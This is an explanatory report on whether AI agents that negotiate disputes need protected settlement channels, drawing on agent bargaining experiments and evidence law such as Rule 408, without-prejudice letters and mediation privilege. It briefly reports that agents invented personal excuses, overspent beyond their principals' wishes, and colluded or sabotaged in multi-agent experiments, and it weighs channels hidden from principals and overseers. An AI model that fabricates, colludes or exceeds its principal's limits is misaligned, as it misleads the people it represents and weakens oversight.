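# Protected settlement channels for AI agents: whether shielding conciliatory talk helps agents resolve disputes

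## AI agents that negotiate, and who can read what they say

A protected settlement channel lets two sides in a dispute exchange offers and other conciliatory messages that certain readers cannot obtain or use. People have long had something like it, because courts in many countries refuse to hear what the parties said while trying to settle. The newer question is whether AI agents that bargain for people and firms need one too, since software tends to keep a copy of everything it sends.

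An AI agent is an AI system that acts for a person or organisation, called its principal. A negotiating agent exchanges messages and offers with another party's system. That party and its agent are together called the counterparty. Most negotiating agents today run on large language models. The principal gives instructions in ordinary language, such as what to buy, what to pay and how hard to push, and the agent writes its own messages in ordinary language too.

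### Agents already close deals

The best documented case is a classified-ads market that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, ran for a week in its San Francisco office in December 2025 and described in *Project Deal* (2026). Claude interviewed each of 69 employees for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and at what prices. The answers became the instructions for that person's agent, and each person had $100 to spend. The agents then negotiated without going back to their principals for approval, even in the middle of a bidding war. Anthropic says it doesn't think anyone should run agents this way in the real world. The agents listed over 500 items and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees handed over the goods afterwards.

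The bargaining looked much like human haggling. One agent offered an old folding bike at $75. The buyer's agent, whose principal had asked it to talk like a cowboy down on his luck, offered $55, and they settled on the seller's counteroffer of $65. The buyer's agent had announced in its opening post that it had up to $100 to spend, which a careful human buyer would not reveal. The post probably gave little away, though, because everyone in this market started with the same $100.

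A sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), followed in September 2026. Employees in six offices had Claude agents haggle over books for them. 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the experiment, mentions that some of the more cooperative agents deliberately accepted a book their principal had ranked lower so that everyone would get one. So agents do make concessions, at least when they represent colleagues and only a book is at stake.

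Beyond office experiments, companies are already using agents to negotiate supplier contracts, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026). *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) cites Walmart's automated negotiation with its suppliers.

These negotiations are all about buying and selling. Two agents who can't agree on the price of a bicycle can simply drop the sale, but if they can't agree on who pays for a broken contract, the dispute goes to a tribunal. The tribunal is whoever decides the dispute when talks fail, whether a judge, a jury, an arbitrator or an automated panel, and it may want to see the agents' messages.

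There is much less evidence of agents settling disputes on their own. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic has been asking law firms how agents should represent people, for example in disputes with customer service, and has considered having users sign a document setting out the agent's task and rules. A press release, Plentisoft's *Resolution.inc Announces Launch of AI-Powered Dispute Resolution Platform* (December 4, 2026), advertises a service on which businesses, customers and AI agents can settle by agreement or mediation, but a launch announcement is not evidence of how well the service works. In ordinary lawsuits, AI mostly advises the client, and attorneys in Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks* complain that it gives litigants unrealistic expectations and makes cases harder to resolve.

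### A dispute over late parts

Suppose a supplier leaves its deliveries to an AI agent, and a batch of machine parts reaches the buyer late. The delay cost the buyer somewhere between $20,000 and $60,000. Only the buyer's side knows the figure. Each firm now has an agent trying to settle, and if they fail, a hearing will cost each side $10,000. (Real disputes cost more than that. Duncan, Leroni and Mahomed (2026), in *(A)I rest my case*, add management time and damaged relationships to the legal fees.)

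Suppose the tribunal would measure the buyer's loss, L, exactly and order the supplier to pay it. After a hearing, the buyer would end up with L minus $10,000, and the supplier would be out of pocket by L plus $10,000. Any settlement between those two figures leaves both sides better off than a hearing and saves them $20,000 in total. But the range depends on L. For a loss of $20,000 it runs from $10,000 to $30,000, and for a loss of $60,000 it runs from $50,000 to $70,000. These ranges don't overlap, so no single payment suits both cases, and the supplier can't tell which case it is in unless the buyer's agent gives it believable information.

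So the agents have to talk, and three sorts of message come up again and again.

- A **concession** gives up part of a claim or position in order to reach agreement. The buyer's agent might write: "We asked for $55,000, but we will take $45,000 if you pay this month."
- An **exploratory offer** is a proposal that a party makes to learn whether a deal is possible, and it does not bind the party making it. From the supplier's agent: "Would something around $35,000 close this? We are not committing to that figure yet."
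- An **admission** is a statement that a fact unfavourable to the speaker is true. From the supplier's agent again: "Our system booked the wrong delivery slot, so the delay was our fault."

Real messages mix exploratory offers with admissions. "We know we were late, so would $35,000 do?" contains an admission followed by an exploratory offer. Even an exploratory offer with no admission in it can be treated as one by a reader who wants one. An offer of $35,000 is not strictly an admission, since the supplier may only want to end the dispute, but a judge who sees it could easily conclude that the supplier thinks it owes at least that much.

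AI agents add another complication because they sometimes make things up. During Project Deal, two agents were arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, and one agent excused a slow reply by saying that life "got busy with moving into my new place". There had been no move. Anthropic suspects that Claude had slipped into playing a human on the internet. The invention was harmless there, but if a supplier's agent smoothed over an awkward moment by apologizing for a mistake that never happened, its message would look like an admission.

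### Who might read the messages

The harm a message can do depends on who can read it and how they may use it. During discovery, the stage before trial, each side must hand over relevant documents that the other side requests. A document that must be handed over is discoverable. It is admissible if the tribunal may later use it as evidence for a given purpose. A message can be discoverable but inadmissible, so the other side's lawyers can read it and plan around it but can't use it at the hearing for the barred purpose. A privileged message has stronger protection because nobody can demand it unless its holder waives the privilege or an exception applies.

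People settle a lot by phone, and a call usually leaves only two memories that may not match. Agents leave text, which their operators usually log, sometimes because a law may require it. A permanent log is one that operators keep indefinitely and that nobody can alter unnoticed. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) explains that in ordinary delegated bargaining, a logged agent ends up revealing every intermediate message, including bids, whether or not the talks produce a deal.

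Calling a channel "protected" therefore says very little until one adds from whom. There are at least five candidates.

The counterparty is the most obvious reader, because the messages go straight to it. Erdogan and colleagues give the example of a buyer who hopes to pay $500 but would go to $1,000 if necessary. The buyer's agent needs to know the $1,000 limit so it can tell when to walk away, but the seller's agent must not learn it. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) points out that even a message revealing low inventory or deadline pressure can shift bargaining leverage. It proposes that a company's own software check each outgoing message, taking into account who will receive it and whether the talks are exploratory or binding. Rules of evidence don't stop the counterparty from using what it learns in the negotiation. If the buyer's agent tells the supplier's agent that the loss was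 $25,000, the supplier will not pay $45,000, even if a court would later disregard the statement. A neutral intermediary, human or machine, might help by hearing each side in confidence and passing on only what the rules allow.

The tribunal reads the messages only if the talks fail. The courts' rule on settlement talk mainly concerns this reader, which could treat the $35,000 offer as the minimum to award.

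Later adversaries, who have a separate dispute, may also want to read the messages. Another customer whose parts arrive late a month after the first dispute would want to know what the supplier paid last time and what the supplier's agent said about the delivery slot. An insurer might want to know too, as might a thief who gets into the log. A promise that the first tribunal will ignore the messages may not protect against any of these readers.

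Hiding an agent's negotiations from its own principal would mostly be a bad idea, because principals have good reason to check them. In simulated consumer sales, *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found agents that overspent or made unreasonable deals. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes one case in which the buyer hoped to pay $500 for a phone and the agent agreed to pay $900. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of the duties that a negotiating agent owes its principal, concludes that reaching an agreement does not prove that the agent represented its principal faithfully.

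The outcome alone may not reveal a poor agent, either. In Project Deal's parallel trial runs, a weaker Claude model represented some of the participants. It sold a broken folding bike for $38, while the stronger model got $65 from the same buyer. Yet participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.06 and 4.05 on a seven-point scale where 4 is even-handed. Reading the messages could help, but there are a lot of them. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even non-technical staff would need half the work week to read everything their Claude agents produce.

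Some designs would still shut the principal out. *Security awareness in LLM agents* studies a design in which both agents bargain inside a secure enclave, which is hardware meant to keep outsiders, including the machine's owner, from reading the contents of the program it runs. The program releases the contract if the agents agree and deletes the whole negotiation if they don't. Deletion would keep the talks from the tribunal and later adversaries, but the buyer in the parts dispute would never learn that its agent had turned down $50,000.

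Regulators and safety overseers, the last group, have an interest in being able to read what agents say to each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of Claude agents, and forecasts that traffic between agents could outgrow traffic involving people before anyone understands how to make it go well. Overseers who share that concern will be wary of a channel that nobody can read.

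A protected channel is a way of exchanging messages so that specified readers cannot obtain or use the content. The restriction can come from law, contract or technical design. A channel could close the talks to the tribunal and later adversaries while leaving them open to the principal and a regulator. The same term would also cover a very different channel, one closed to the principal and the regulator but open to the tribunal and later adversaries.

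### The argument for protected channels

Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that the policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet". Whether those frameworks should include protected channels depends on an argument with four premises, all of which must be true.

1. **A usable record deters concessions.** The reasoning has a close relative in ordinary bargaining. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, explain that both sides share the gains from disclosure while the risk of exploitation falls on whoever discloses, so each holds back even when both would prefer the deal that openness makes possible. They had pairs of people negotiate the sale of a web domain, after which an AI intermediary interviewed each side in confidence and suggested better terms. The pairs adopted its proposal 87% of the time.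 This is encouraging, but the comparison group had no intermediary at all, so the experiment can't say how much of the effect came from confidentiality. Their negotiators also had the counterparty to fear, and not a judge.

2. **This holds for AI agents and their principals, and not only for people talking.** An agent has no career to protect and may write the same message whoever is going to read it. Its principal may still care, and may instruct it never to admit fault in writing, in which case the deterrent works through the instructions. It would be risky to assume that all agents react alike. When Erdogan and colleagues showed trading agents the counterparty's exact valuations in place of a mere ranking, GPT-6 Sol's joint gains fell from 98% to 91% of the maximum, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 72% to 86%. That experiment varied what the agents knew about each other. Who could read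 their messages is a separate variable, and there is no obvious reason to expect more uniformity.

3. **A channel can deliver the protection it promises.** A contract binds only those who signed it, a court elsewhere may follow other rules, and an enclave is only as good as its hardware and the program inside. If the supplier relies on the promise and the promise fails, it is worse off than if its agent had kept quiet.

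4. **The gains exceed the harm from abuse.** In the parts dispute the gain is easy to count: $20,000 in hearing costs that the two firms keep. The harm can fall on people who are not in the conversation. If the supplier's agent mentioned during the talks that the late parts had also failed a safety test, whoever ends up using the buyer's machines would want somebody to be able to read that message.

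## Why courts shield settlement talk, and how strongly

Long before AI agents existed, courts were acting on the idea that people are less willing to make concessions when a record of them can be used against them. The best-known result is Rule 408 of the Federal Rules of Evidence (2023), which limits what US federal courts may hear about settlement talks. Most states have a version of it; *Impeaching Lying Parties with Their Statements During Negotiation* (Rambo, 2000) counted at least 41. The rule is much narrower than the blanket protection for settlement talks that people often take it to be.

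### What Rule 408 bars

The rule applies only where there is a disputed claim. Part (a) keeps out evidence of any offer, promise, payment or acceptance made to settle the claim, and of what the parties said and did while negotiating about it. In the dispute over late parts, it covers both the offer "Would something around $35,000 close this?" and the statement "Our system booked the wrong delivery slot", which was made during negotiations.

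They are covered only against certain uses, though. Neither side may use the talks to prove or disprove the claim's validity or amount. Nor may either side use them to attack a witness's credibility (impeach the witness) by showing that the witness told a different story during the talks. The bar applies to evidence offered "on behalf of any party", so the supplier can't bring up its own $35,000 offer to show how reasonable it was.

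The rule protects settlement talk only when the claim is disputed. A debtor who admits owing $40,000 and asks the creditor to take $30,000 gets no protection, because the drafting committee thought the rule's policy had no bearing on a debt that nobody contests. It can also be hard to tell when a dispute has begun. In *Protecting the Confidentiality of Settlement Negotiations*, Brazil (1988), a federal magistrate who had hosted many settlement conferences, found courts that required a disagreement to be well advanced before they would protect the talks. In one case, two tire companies exchanged letters about which of them could use the name "Bigfoot", and Goodyear answered that a lawsuit would last long enough for it to get all the benefit it wanted from the name. An appeals court admitted the letters as ordinary business correspondence because the companies had not yet reached the point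 of threatened litigation. Another court found it enough that a lawsuit was a reasonable prospect.

Massachusetts courts don't require a threat of litigation either, but they do require a dispute, according to the Massachusetts Guide to Evidence's *Section 408. Compromise offers and negotiations in civil cases* (2025). A driver who said after an accident "I guess I owe you a fender" had admitted liability, because there was no dispute yet to settle. If a supplier's agent sends a polite apology on the morning the parts fail to arrive, that apology could also be treated as an admission.

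Showing a document in negotiations doesn't protect it. If the supplier's agent attaches a copy of a booking log that records the wrong delivery slot to a settlement offer, the buyer can still demand the log and use it. Trans-Lex, a reference collection on international commercial law, describes the same limit in arbitration, where a party may not turn negotiations into a "grave of facts" by disclosing material just to keep it from the arbitrators.

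Part (a) also has an exception for some criminal cases. If a safety regulator brings a claim over the parts and the supplier admits to the regulator that it knew about a defect, prosecutors may later use that admission in a criminal trial. They cannot use the supplier's offer to settle with the regulator as an admission of guilt. The exception also doesn't cover what the supplier said in private talks with the buyer.

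### Evidence for "another purpose"

Part (b) lets a court admit any of this material for a purpose that part (a) doesn't prohibit. The text lists three examples: showing that a witness is biased, answering a complaint of undue delay, and proving an effort to obstruct a criminal investigation. Courts have added many more.

Bias comes up when one of several defendants settles and then helps the plaintiff. Brazil describes a case against the aircraft maker Cessna in which another defendant settled by paying the plaintiff ten dollars and providing an employee as an expert witness. The jury was entitled to hear about that deal because it gave a reason to doubt the expert. In another case, three defendants settled for ten dollars each, and the trial judge mentioned the amount while explaining to the jury why they were no longer in the case. The appeals court ordered the case reconsidered. Jurors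 could easily conclude from the amount that the plaintiffs thought the three blameless and the remaining defendant solely responsible, and there was no proper reason to tell jurors the figure.

Courts have also admitted settlements to show what somebody knew. In a 1987 police violence case, a court let the plaintiff use the city's settlement of an earlier brutality claim to show that the city was on notice of aggressive behaviour by its officers. Another customer of the parts supplier might likewise argue that an earlier settlement shows the supplier knew its booking system was unreliable. Other accepted uses include proving that an insurer refused in bad faith to settle, proving what a settlement contract covers, and exposing fraud or threats in the talks.

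As a backstop, Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value. Brazil argued that judges should apply this test every time settlement talk is offered under Rule 408(b). But a negotiator can't predict how a judge will apply it, or for which "other purpose" someone will offer the talk at a trial two years later. Brazil concluded that a careful lawyer has to stay guarded when dealing directly with the other side, which is more or less what Rule 408 was supposed to prevent.

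### From bare offers to whole conversations

Before Congress enacted the rule in 1975, most American courts excluded offers of compromise but not the statements of fact that came with them. In *Of Purposes Not Prohibited*, Collins and Halaby illustrate this with a tax case in which the Internal Revenue Service was pursuing a man named Tuschman for $131,580. Tuschman testified that most of a $120,000 bond in his name belonged to his son, but he had earlier sent the agency a letter that listed the whole bond as his own and ended with an offer to settle. The appeals court held that the letter was admissible despite the offer.

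Lawyers knew how to get around this. They spoke hypothetically ("if my client did own the whole bond, would you accept it in settlement?") or said that they were speaking "without prejudice". Clients without such lawyers said what had happened and had their words repeated in court. The drafting committee thought this inhibited frank talk, even among lawyers, and led to side disputes over which sentences counted as part of the offer, so it chose to protect everything the parties said in the negotiations.

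Government agencies objected because they expected people to keep quiet about the facts until formal compromise talks began, then disclose everything at once in the hope of immunity. The House of Representatives agreed and rewrote the rule so that plain factual assertions would stay admissible. The Senate restored the protection, calling the trick of phrasing admissions hypothetically "a preference for the sophisticated, and a trap for the unwary". To reassure the agencies, the Senate added a sentence clarifying that evidence available from other sources would remain available, and Congress passed that version. A later committee deleted the sentence as superfluous. An AI agent could easily phrase every admission hypothetically, so the trap the Senate worried about is mostly a problem for people.

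Courts then disagreed for thirty years about how far the protection went. The advisory committee on the evidence rules took up three of the disagreements, which its chair described to the judiciary's rules committee in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Smith, 2005).

Some courts let a party introduce its own settlement offer, reasoning that a party who wants its offer known doesn't need protection from it. The committee unanimously rejected this approach. It feared that parties would make offers just to create evidence for the judge, and that lawyers would have to testify about who had offered what, which can force them off the case. Exact transcripts kept by agents would largely remove the need for lawyers to testify. But transcripts wouldn't stop parties from making offers to create evidence, and agents might make that problem worse because they can easily produce many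 reasonable-looking offers.

The committee also agreed unanimously that settlement statements should not be used for impeachment. Some courts had let a party use the other side's statements to contradict its testimony at trial. Almost any two accounts of the same event differ somewhere, so parties had reason to fear that anything they said in negotiations would later look inconsistent. The rule has barred impeachment with settlement statements since December 2006. Massachusetts courts still allow settlement evidence to attack a witness's credibility, so the protection can depend on which court hears the case.

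Criminal cases took much longer. The Justice Department wanted to keep using what people tell tax investigators and other officials while trying to settle. The first draft went further and would have let prosecutors use statements from any civil settlement talks, including private ones. Public commenters were hostile to the draft, pointing out that a private party could threaten to pass the other side's admissions to the government. The practising lawyers on the committee added that a client often has to apologize to an adversary to get a good settlement, and nobody would apologize if a prosecutor could quote the apology. The committee therefore narrowed the exception to negotiations with government agencies and approved it by five votes to two in an email ballot.

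### Does an offer prove anything?

One of the drafting committee's two reasons for keeping settlement offers out of evidence was that an offer is irrelevant, since it may show only "a desire for peace" and no belief that the other side is right. American courts relied heavily on this reason before 1975.

In the parts dispute, a hearing costs each side $10,000, so even a supplier certain of winning would pay up to $10,000 to avoid one. An offer of $8,000 is therefore no evidence of fault. An offer of $35,000 makes financial sense only if the supplier expects to be ordered to pay at least $25,000, though it could have other motives, such as keeping a good customer. The buyer's concessions can be even more revealing, since the buyer knows the true loss. If its agent would accept $45,000, and the tribunal would award the loss in full, the loss can't be more than $55,000, because with a bigger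 loss the buyer would do better at the hearing.

The committee recognized this problem, writing in its note that the strength of the irrelevance argument varies with the size of the offer relative to the claim. That reasoning would support a rule that excludes small offers and admits large ones, but Congress did not adopt that rule.

The irrelevance argument is even weaker for statements of fact. A statement like "Our system booked the wrong delivery slot" is highly relevant evidence. Older courts excluded offers because they considered them irrelevant, so they still admitted the facts stated alongside those offers.

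Some judges have tried to extend the argument by saying that negotiators exaggerate, posture, and may assume disputed facts to be true for the sake of a deal, so their statements would mislead a court. This argument has some merit, but a discussion published by the State Bar of Michigan contrasts it with lawyers' professional duty not to knowingly make false statements of material fact to others. A lawyer who claimed to have only been posturing would be in an awkward position. The 2006 committee also accepted that admissions can be useful evidence. It let prosecutors use a direct admission of fault made to a regulator, but excluded the offer to settle because an offer is weak proof of guilt.

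### Would people stop talking?

The other reason is public policy, which the drafters found "more consistently impressive". Settlements save everybody the cost of a trial, and people will not negotiate openly if the other side can use their words against them.

Brazil gives the best account of how this protection is supposed to work. If only the numbers are protected, the parties will exchange only numbers. Each side learns that the other wants $55,000 or will pay $20,000, but not why. Broader protection lets them share the reasoning and evidence behind the figures, which Brazil thought was what moved people toward agreement. The supplier in the parts dispute certainly needs that information, because a buyer who lost $20,000 would like to be paid for a $60,000 loss, and the supplier learns little from the demand alone.

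Even if a tribunal familiar with posturing would give the $35,000 offer only a little weight, the supplier has some reason not to make it, a trade-off that economists have modelled formally. If the tribunal would ignore the offer completely, excluding it does no harm. The supplier also has to decide what to write before it knows who will judge the case or how good they are at discounting offers. Jurors are harder to predict because they may never have negotiated a legal settlement. Brazil doubted that a judge's instructions could undo the damage once jurors had heard an offer.

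Rambo's objection is more serious. She argues that confidentiality hardly changes what honest people say about the facts, so the ban on impeachment mainly helps liars. Her example is a professor who accuses her university of paying her less than her male colleagues. In mediation, the dean and the university's lawyer dismiss the idea that pay depends on student evaluations. The talks fail, the professor sues, and the university argues that her pay reflects her poor student evaluations. Under the current rule, her lawyer can't confront the dean with the earlier statement. Rambo would keep confidentiality because she thinks it helps people discuss their internal difficulties and what it would take to settle. She would allow impeachment only where the earlier statement clearly shows an intentional misrepresentation.

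Brazil had already considered a broader version of this proposal and doubted that it would catch many liars. Few cases reach trial, so negotiators have little fear of being exposed there, and somebody who lies in the talks will probably repeat the lie in court, leaving no inconsistency to expose. Lawyers also do most of the talking, and their words may not count against a client's testimony. Honest people often contradict themselves too. Rambo's requirement of clear, intentional misrepresentation would protect most of them, but a cautious negotiator might still worry about having to argue over it.

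Neither of them had data, and Brazil said openly that courts on both sides were making educated guesses. The textbook *Understanding Evidence*, from Carolina Academic Press, states that settlement offers "would quickly disappear" without such a rule, which is a strong prediction to make without a measurement. The best support in the rule's history is probably the testimony of the lawyers on the 2005 committee, who had seen apologies settle cases. But they were speaking about human clients, and about the fear of prosecution in particular.

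### The English "without prejudice" rule

English courts have a similar rule, named after the words "without prejudice" that lawyers put at the top of settlement letters. The rule can apply even without those words, because the test is whether the parties were genuinely trying to settle a dispute.

The leading case is Rush & Tompkins v Greater London Council, which the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided in 1988. A building contractor had sued the council and one of its own subcontractors over a housing project, then settled with the council. The subcontractor, still fighting its part of the case, wanted to see the settlement letters because they might show how the contractor and the council had valued its claim. The Lords refused, holding that the letters stayed protected after the settlement, against the subcontractor as well as between the two parties who had written them.

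English judges base the rule on the public policy of encouraging people to settle and on an implied agreement. The agreement is implied because people who negotiate "without prejudice" understand that neither will use the other's words in court. Under a similar rule in a 1925 Massachusetts case, an admission was excluded if both parties had understood the talks to be without prejudice.

The two foundations differ in how they treat outsiders. An implied agreement between the contractor and the council could not explain why the subcontractor, which had agreed to nothing, should be kept from the letters. Policy could, because the contractor might never have negotiated frankly with the council if the subcontractor was going to read them. Parties can tailor an agreement to their needs. But a confidentiality agreement between two AI agents does not bind outsiders, which is the same problem the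 contractor and the council would have had without the policy.

### Inadmissible, undiscoverable, privileged

Rule 408 does not address whether outsiders may read settlement letters, which is what the English subcontractor wanted to do. Frost Brown Todd's *The Settlement Privilege* explains that this omission makes no difference to the people who took part in the talks, since they already know what was said. It matters a great deal to everyone else, such as the supplier's next customer with late parts, who would like to know what the supplier's agent told the first buyer.

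If the messages are merely **inadmissible**, the customer can demand them in discovery and read that the supplier's system booked the wrong slot. It can then ask for the booking records and question the staff who run the system, so it may never need to show the message to the tribunal. The tribunal might also admit the message, because Rule 408 covers negotiations "about the claim", and the customer can argue that its own claim is a different one.

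If the messages are **undiscoverable**, the customer can't get them through a routine request. Courts that give this protection usually make it conditional, so a customer who shows a strong enough need and has no other way to get the information may still see the messages.

If the messages are **privileged**, even a strong need is normally not enough, and the supplier can keep them back whatever they contain.

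When a government is a party, outsiders may also be able to read the settlement correspondence. Brazil found that the press and others had used the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to federal records, to obtain settlement letters that agencies had exchanged with their opponents, without needing a lawsuit of their own. In one case, a county obtained the Justice Department's settlement correspondence even though the appeals court accepted that disclosure would make future settlements harder. Congress had written no exemption for settlement talks, and the judges refused to create one.

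### American courts disagree about outsiders

Courts have treated private settlement talks inconsistently. In 2006, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin described courts as "all over the map" on Rule 408. The inconsistency stemmed mainly from a 2003 federal appeals court decision.

Judge Suhrheinrich (2003) gives the facts of that decision in *The Goodyear Tire & Rubber Company v. Chiles Power Supply, Inc.* Homeowners around Vail, Colorado, sued Goodyear and Heatway after the rubber hoses in their heating systems failed. Goodyear had made the hoses, and Heatway had built the systems. The two companies were also fighting each other in a separate lawsuit in Ohio, and their settlement talks broke down. Heatway's co-founder then told a trade magazine that Goodyear had offered cash and protection from the homeowners' lawsuits if Heatway would sign a paper blaming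 the homeowners and contractors. Goodyear called this false. The homeowners wanted to know what had been said in the talks.

The court refused to let the homeowners find out, and recognised a settlement privilege. It reasoned that parties need to be able to make hypothetical concessions and propose creative trades, and that they won't do so if a third party can use their proposals later. It added that statements in negotiations are often unreliable, and that the homeowners hadn't shown a legitimate use for these. The privilege covers what the parties say, but outsiders can still prove that the talks took place.

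One of the court's arguments was that there was no transcript, so the homeowners would have had to question everybody in the room, including the lawyers and the judge who had hosted the talks. With AI agents there would usually be a transcript, so this argument for a privilege would largely disappear. The result is also troubling if the co-founder's account was true, because the privilege then hid from the homeowners, whose heating had broken, an attempt to buy a false explanation of why the hoses failed.

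A November 2010 survey, available from the law firm Porter Wright, found that most federal courts outside that circuit had declined to adopt the privilege and that some judges within the circuit had misgivings. Its advice to companies was to negotiate as if later opponents could read everything.

The fullest rejection came from the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases, in *In Re MSTG, Inc.* (2012), an opinion by Judge Dyk. MSTG owned patents on mobile phone technology and had sued AT&T and several other companies. It settled with the others, mostly by granting licences. AT&T wanted to see the negotiations behind those licences because they might help show what a reasonable royalty would be. MSTG's expert had dismissed the licences as compromises made to end litigation, relying on testimony from an MSTG executive. The trial court thought it unfair for MSTG to use that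 explanation and then withhold the documents that could test it.

Dyk gave five reasons against a privilege for settlement talks. The court knew of no state that recognised one outside mediation. Congress had considered settlement talks when it passed Rule 408 and chose to limit only their admissibility. The experts who drafted the original evidence rules did not include it among the nine privileges they proposed. People routinely settle without one. A privilege would also need so many exceptions that nobody could rely on it.

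People routinely settle with Rule 408 already in place, so their settlements can't show that the rule is unnecessary. They do suggest that further secrecy isn't essential, although it might have helped resolve some cases that failed to settle. A federal court in Washington rejected the privilege in 2005, partly because nobody had presented a "compelling empirical case" for its benefits.

In 1988, Brazil recommended a compromise between a full privilege and ordinary discovery, in which judges would presume that settlement talks are off limits and order disclosure only if the person asking shows a need that clearly outweighs the policy of encouraging settlement. Many federal trial courts adopted some version of this. In Delaware and the neighbouring states, some judges required a strong need and no alternative source, while others required the person asking to show that the documents would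 probably lead to admissible evidence.

In October 2025 Judge Bibas (2025), in *JPMorgan Chase Bank, N.A. v. Argus Info. & Advisory Servs. Inc*, refused to give settlement talks any special protection from discovery. JPMorgan had accused Argus, a data company, of misusing its trade secrets. Argus handed over a document from its settlement communications with the government, then tried to take it back, but Bibas let JPMorgan keep it. The federal discovery rule covers any relevant and proportionate material that isn't privileged, even if it is inadmissible. Bibas acknowledged that there might be good reasons to treat settlement talks differently, but said a trial court can't add a limit that the rules don't contain.

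Argus never asked for a settlement privilege, so the decision leaves open whether one exists. As a trial-court ruling, it doesn't bind other judges, though they may well find it persuasive. Its reasoning is based directly on the text of the rules, and a court that accepts it must either recognise a privilege or treat settlement messages like any other business record. Judges can still block requests that are oppressive or unduly burdensome, but producing a searchable log of an agent's messages is not much of a burden.

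### Mediation gets more

The law protects mediation, in which a neutral person helps the parties negotiate, more readily than it protects direct settlement talks. Dyk noted that every state had apparently enacted some mediation privilege. California's is among the broadest. According to the Daily Journal's *Mediation's Confidentiality Controversy*, the state's statute makes what people say for the purpose of a mediation neither admissible nor discoverable in civil proceedings.

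The Uniform Mediation Act is a model for such laws. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts legislation for US states to adopt, completed it in 2001, and about a dozen states and the District of Columbia have enacted it. The Act makes mediation communications privileged, so each party can refuse to disclose what anyone said in the mediation and can stop others from disclosing it. The parties can waive this privilege only if all of them agree. The mediator has a separate privilege and can refuse to testify even if both parties want the testimony.

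If the parts buyer and the supplier had used a mediator, the later customer could not have demanded the message about the delivery slot, and the supplier could have objected if the buyer offered to disclose it in the customer's lawsuit. The booking log would still be available, because the Act, like Rule 408, does not protect evidence that exists independently of the talks. The Act also makes exceptions for threats of violence and plans to commit a crime, among other things. In a few situations, including felony trials, a judge can also order disclosure after a private hearing if the evidence is unavailable elsewhere and the need for it substantially outweighs the interest in confidentiality.

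This protection is far stronger than Rule 408's, which also strengthens Rambo's objection. If the university in her example had negotiated under such a statute, the professor could not have used the dean's answer even for "another purpose". Brazil, who was more comfortable with secrecy, suggested for this reason that people who cared about confidentiality should consider mediation. But the extra protection depends on having a mediator. Two firms that send each other the same concessions directly have only Rule 408 and any further protection they can persuade a judge to add.

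## Whether existing rules cover messages between AI agents

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether Rule 408 covers messages that software wrote. The closest rulings are about what people typed into chatbots or let an AI tool read. Rule 408's wording and older law on computers that make contracts suggest that judges would protect most of what two agents write while settling a dispute. They would probably not protect what the agents wrote in the days before the dispute.

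### When bargaining turns into a dispute

Suppose the machine parts are due on Monday. When they don't arrive, the buyer's agent asks for a new date, and the supplier's agent replies, "Our system booked the wrong delivery slot. Thursday at the latest." On Wednesday the buyer's agent asks for a discount on the next order to make up for the trouble, and the supplier's agent offers 5%. On Friday the buyer's agent demands $55,000. The supplier's agent says the firm owes nowhere near that much and asks whether $35,000 would close the matter.

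Rule 408 should cover Friday's offer, because it is an attempt to compromise on a claim whose amount the supplier disputes. Monday's message came before anybody had claimed anything, so the rule doesn't protect it. Wednesday's 5% is harder to classify, because it could be the first step of a settlement or just a way to keep a customer happy.

In Deere v. International Harvester, a 1983 patent case between two makers of farm machinery, the appeals court held that Rule 408 could not apply to an offer to license a patent that nobody had yet contested. The same test appears in *Settlement and Negotiations* (2025), training slides from the law firm Fish & Richardson, which include the warning that the dispute must exist at the time of the talks. The buyer's lawsuit in March therefore doesn't protect the supplier's 5% message from Wednesday. Every message in Project Deal, Anthropic's office market,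 would also have been usable in court, since nobody there had a claim against anybody else.

The party that wants a message kept out of evidence must show that it belonged to settlement talks. In the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, this takes a "substantial showing", according to commentary on NHC v. Centaur from CaseMine, a legal research service. Judges there look at a message's content and timing. They refused to shield status emails sent before the NHC lawsuit. In an earlier case, they admitted a letter because it lacked the hallmarks of a settlement negotiation, even though its writer was trying to avoid litigation.

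Agents will make it harder to tell when ordinary business talk becomes settlement talk. People usually mark the change, for example by having a lawyer take over from the sales staff or by suggesting a phone call. Two agents can go from rescheduling a delivery to compromising a claim within a minute, in the same thread and the same friendly tone. A judge who looks at content would give little weight to a "settlement communication" label if the agent put it on every message, including the delivery schedule. It would probably help more if the agent wrote down, before offering any money, what the claim is and which part the supplier disputes.

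Even Friday's offer is protected mainly in the buyer's own case. The Fish & Richardson slides list a 1992 appeal, Broadcort Capital v. Summa Medical, in which Rule 408 did not bar evidence that the defendant had settled with someone else over an earlier, separate transaction. The supplier's next customer with late parts would be in much the same position as that plaintiff. In a 1982 decision about a water district, however, the court would not let the district use the US government's settlement with a landowner to reduce what the district owed the government. So the rule can cover settlements with third parties, but a supplier that makes hundreds of separate sales can't rely on that protection.

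### Whose words they are

If the buyer tries to use Monday's message about the delivery slot, the supplier may object that nobody at the firm wrote it. American courts normally exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Rule 801(d)(2) exempts a party's own statements when its opponent offers them, along with statements that its employees and authorised representatives made within their role. The drafters had people in mind, but a judge could treat an AI agent as an authorised representative, or treat its message as the supplier's own, just as a letter from an automatic billing system is the company's letter.

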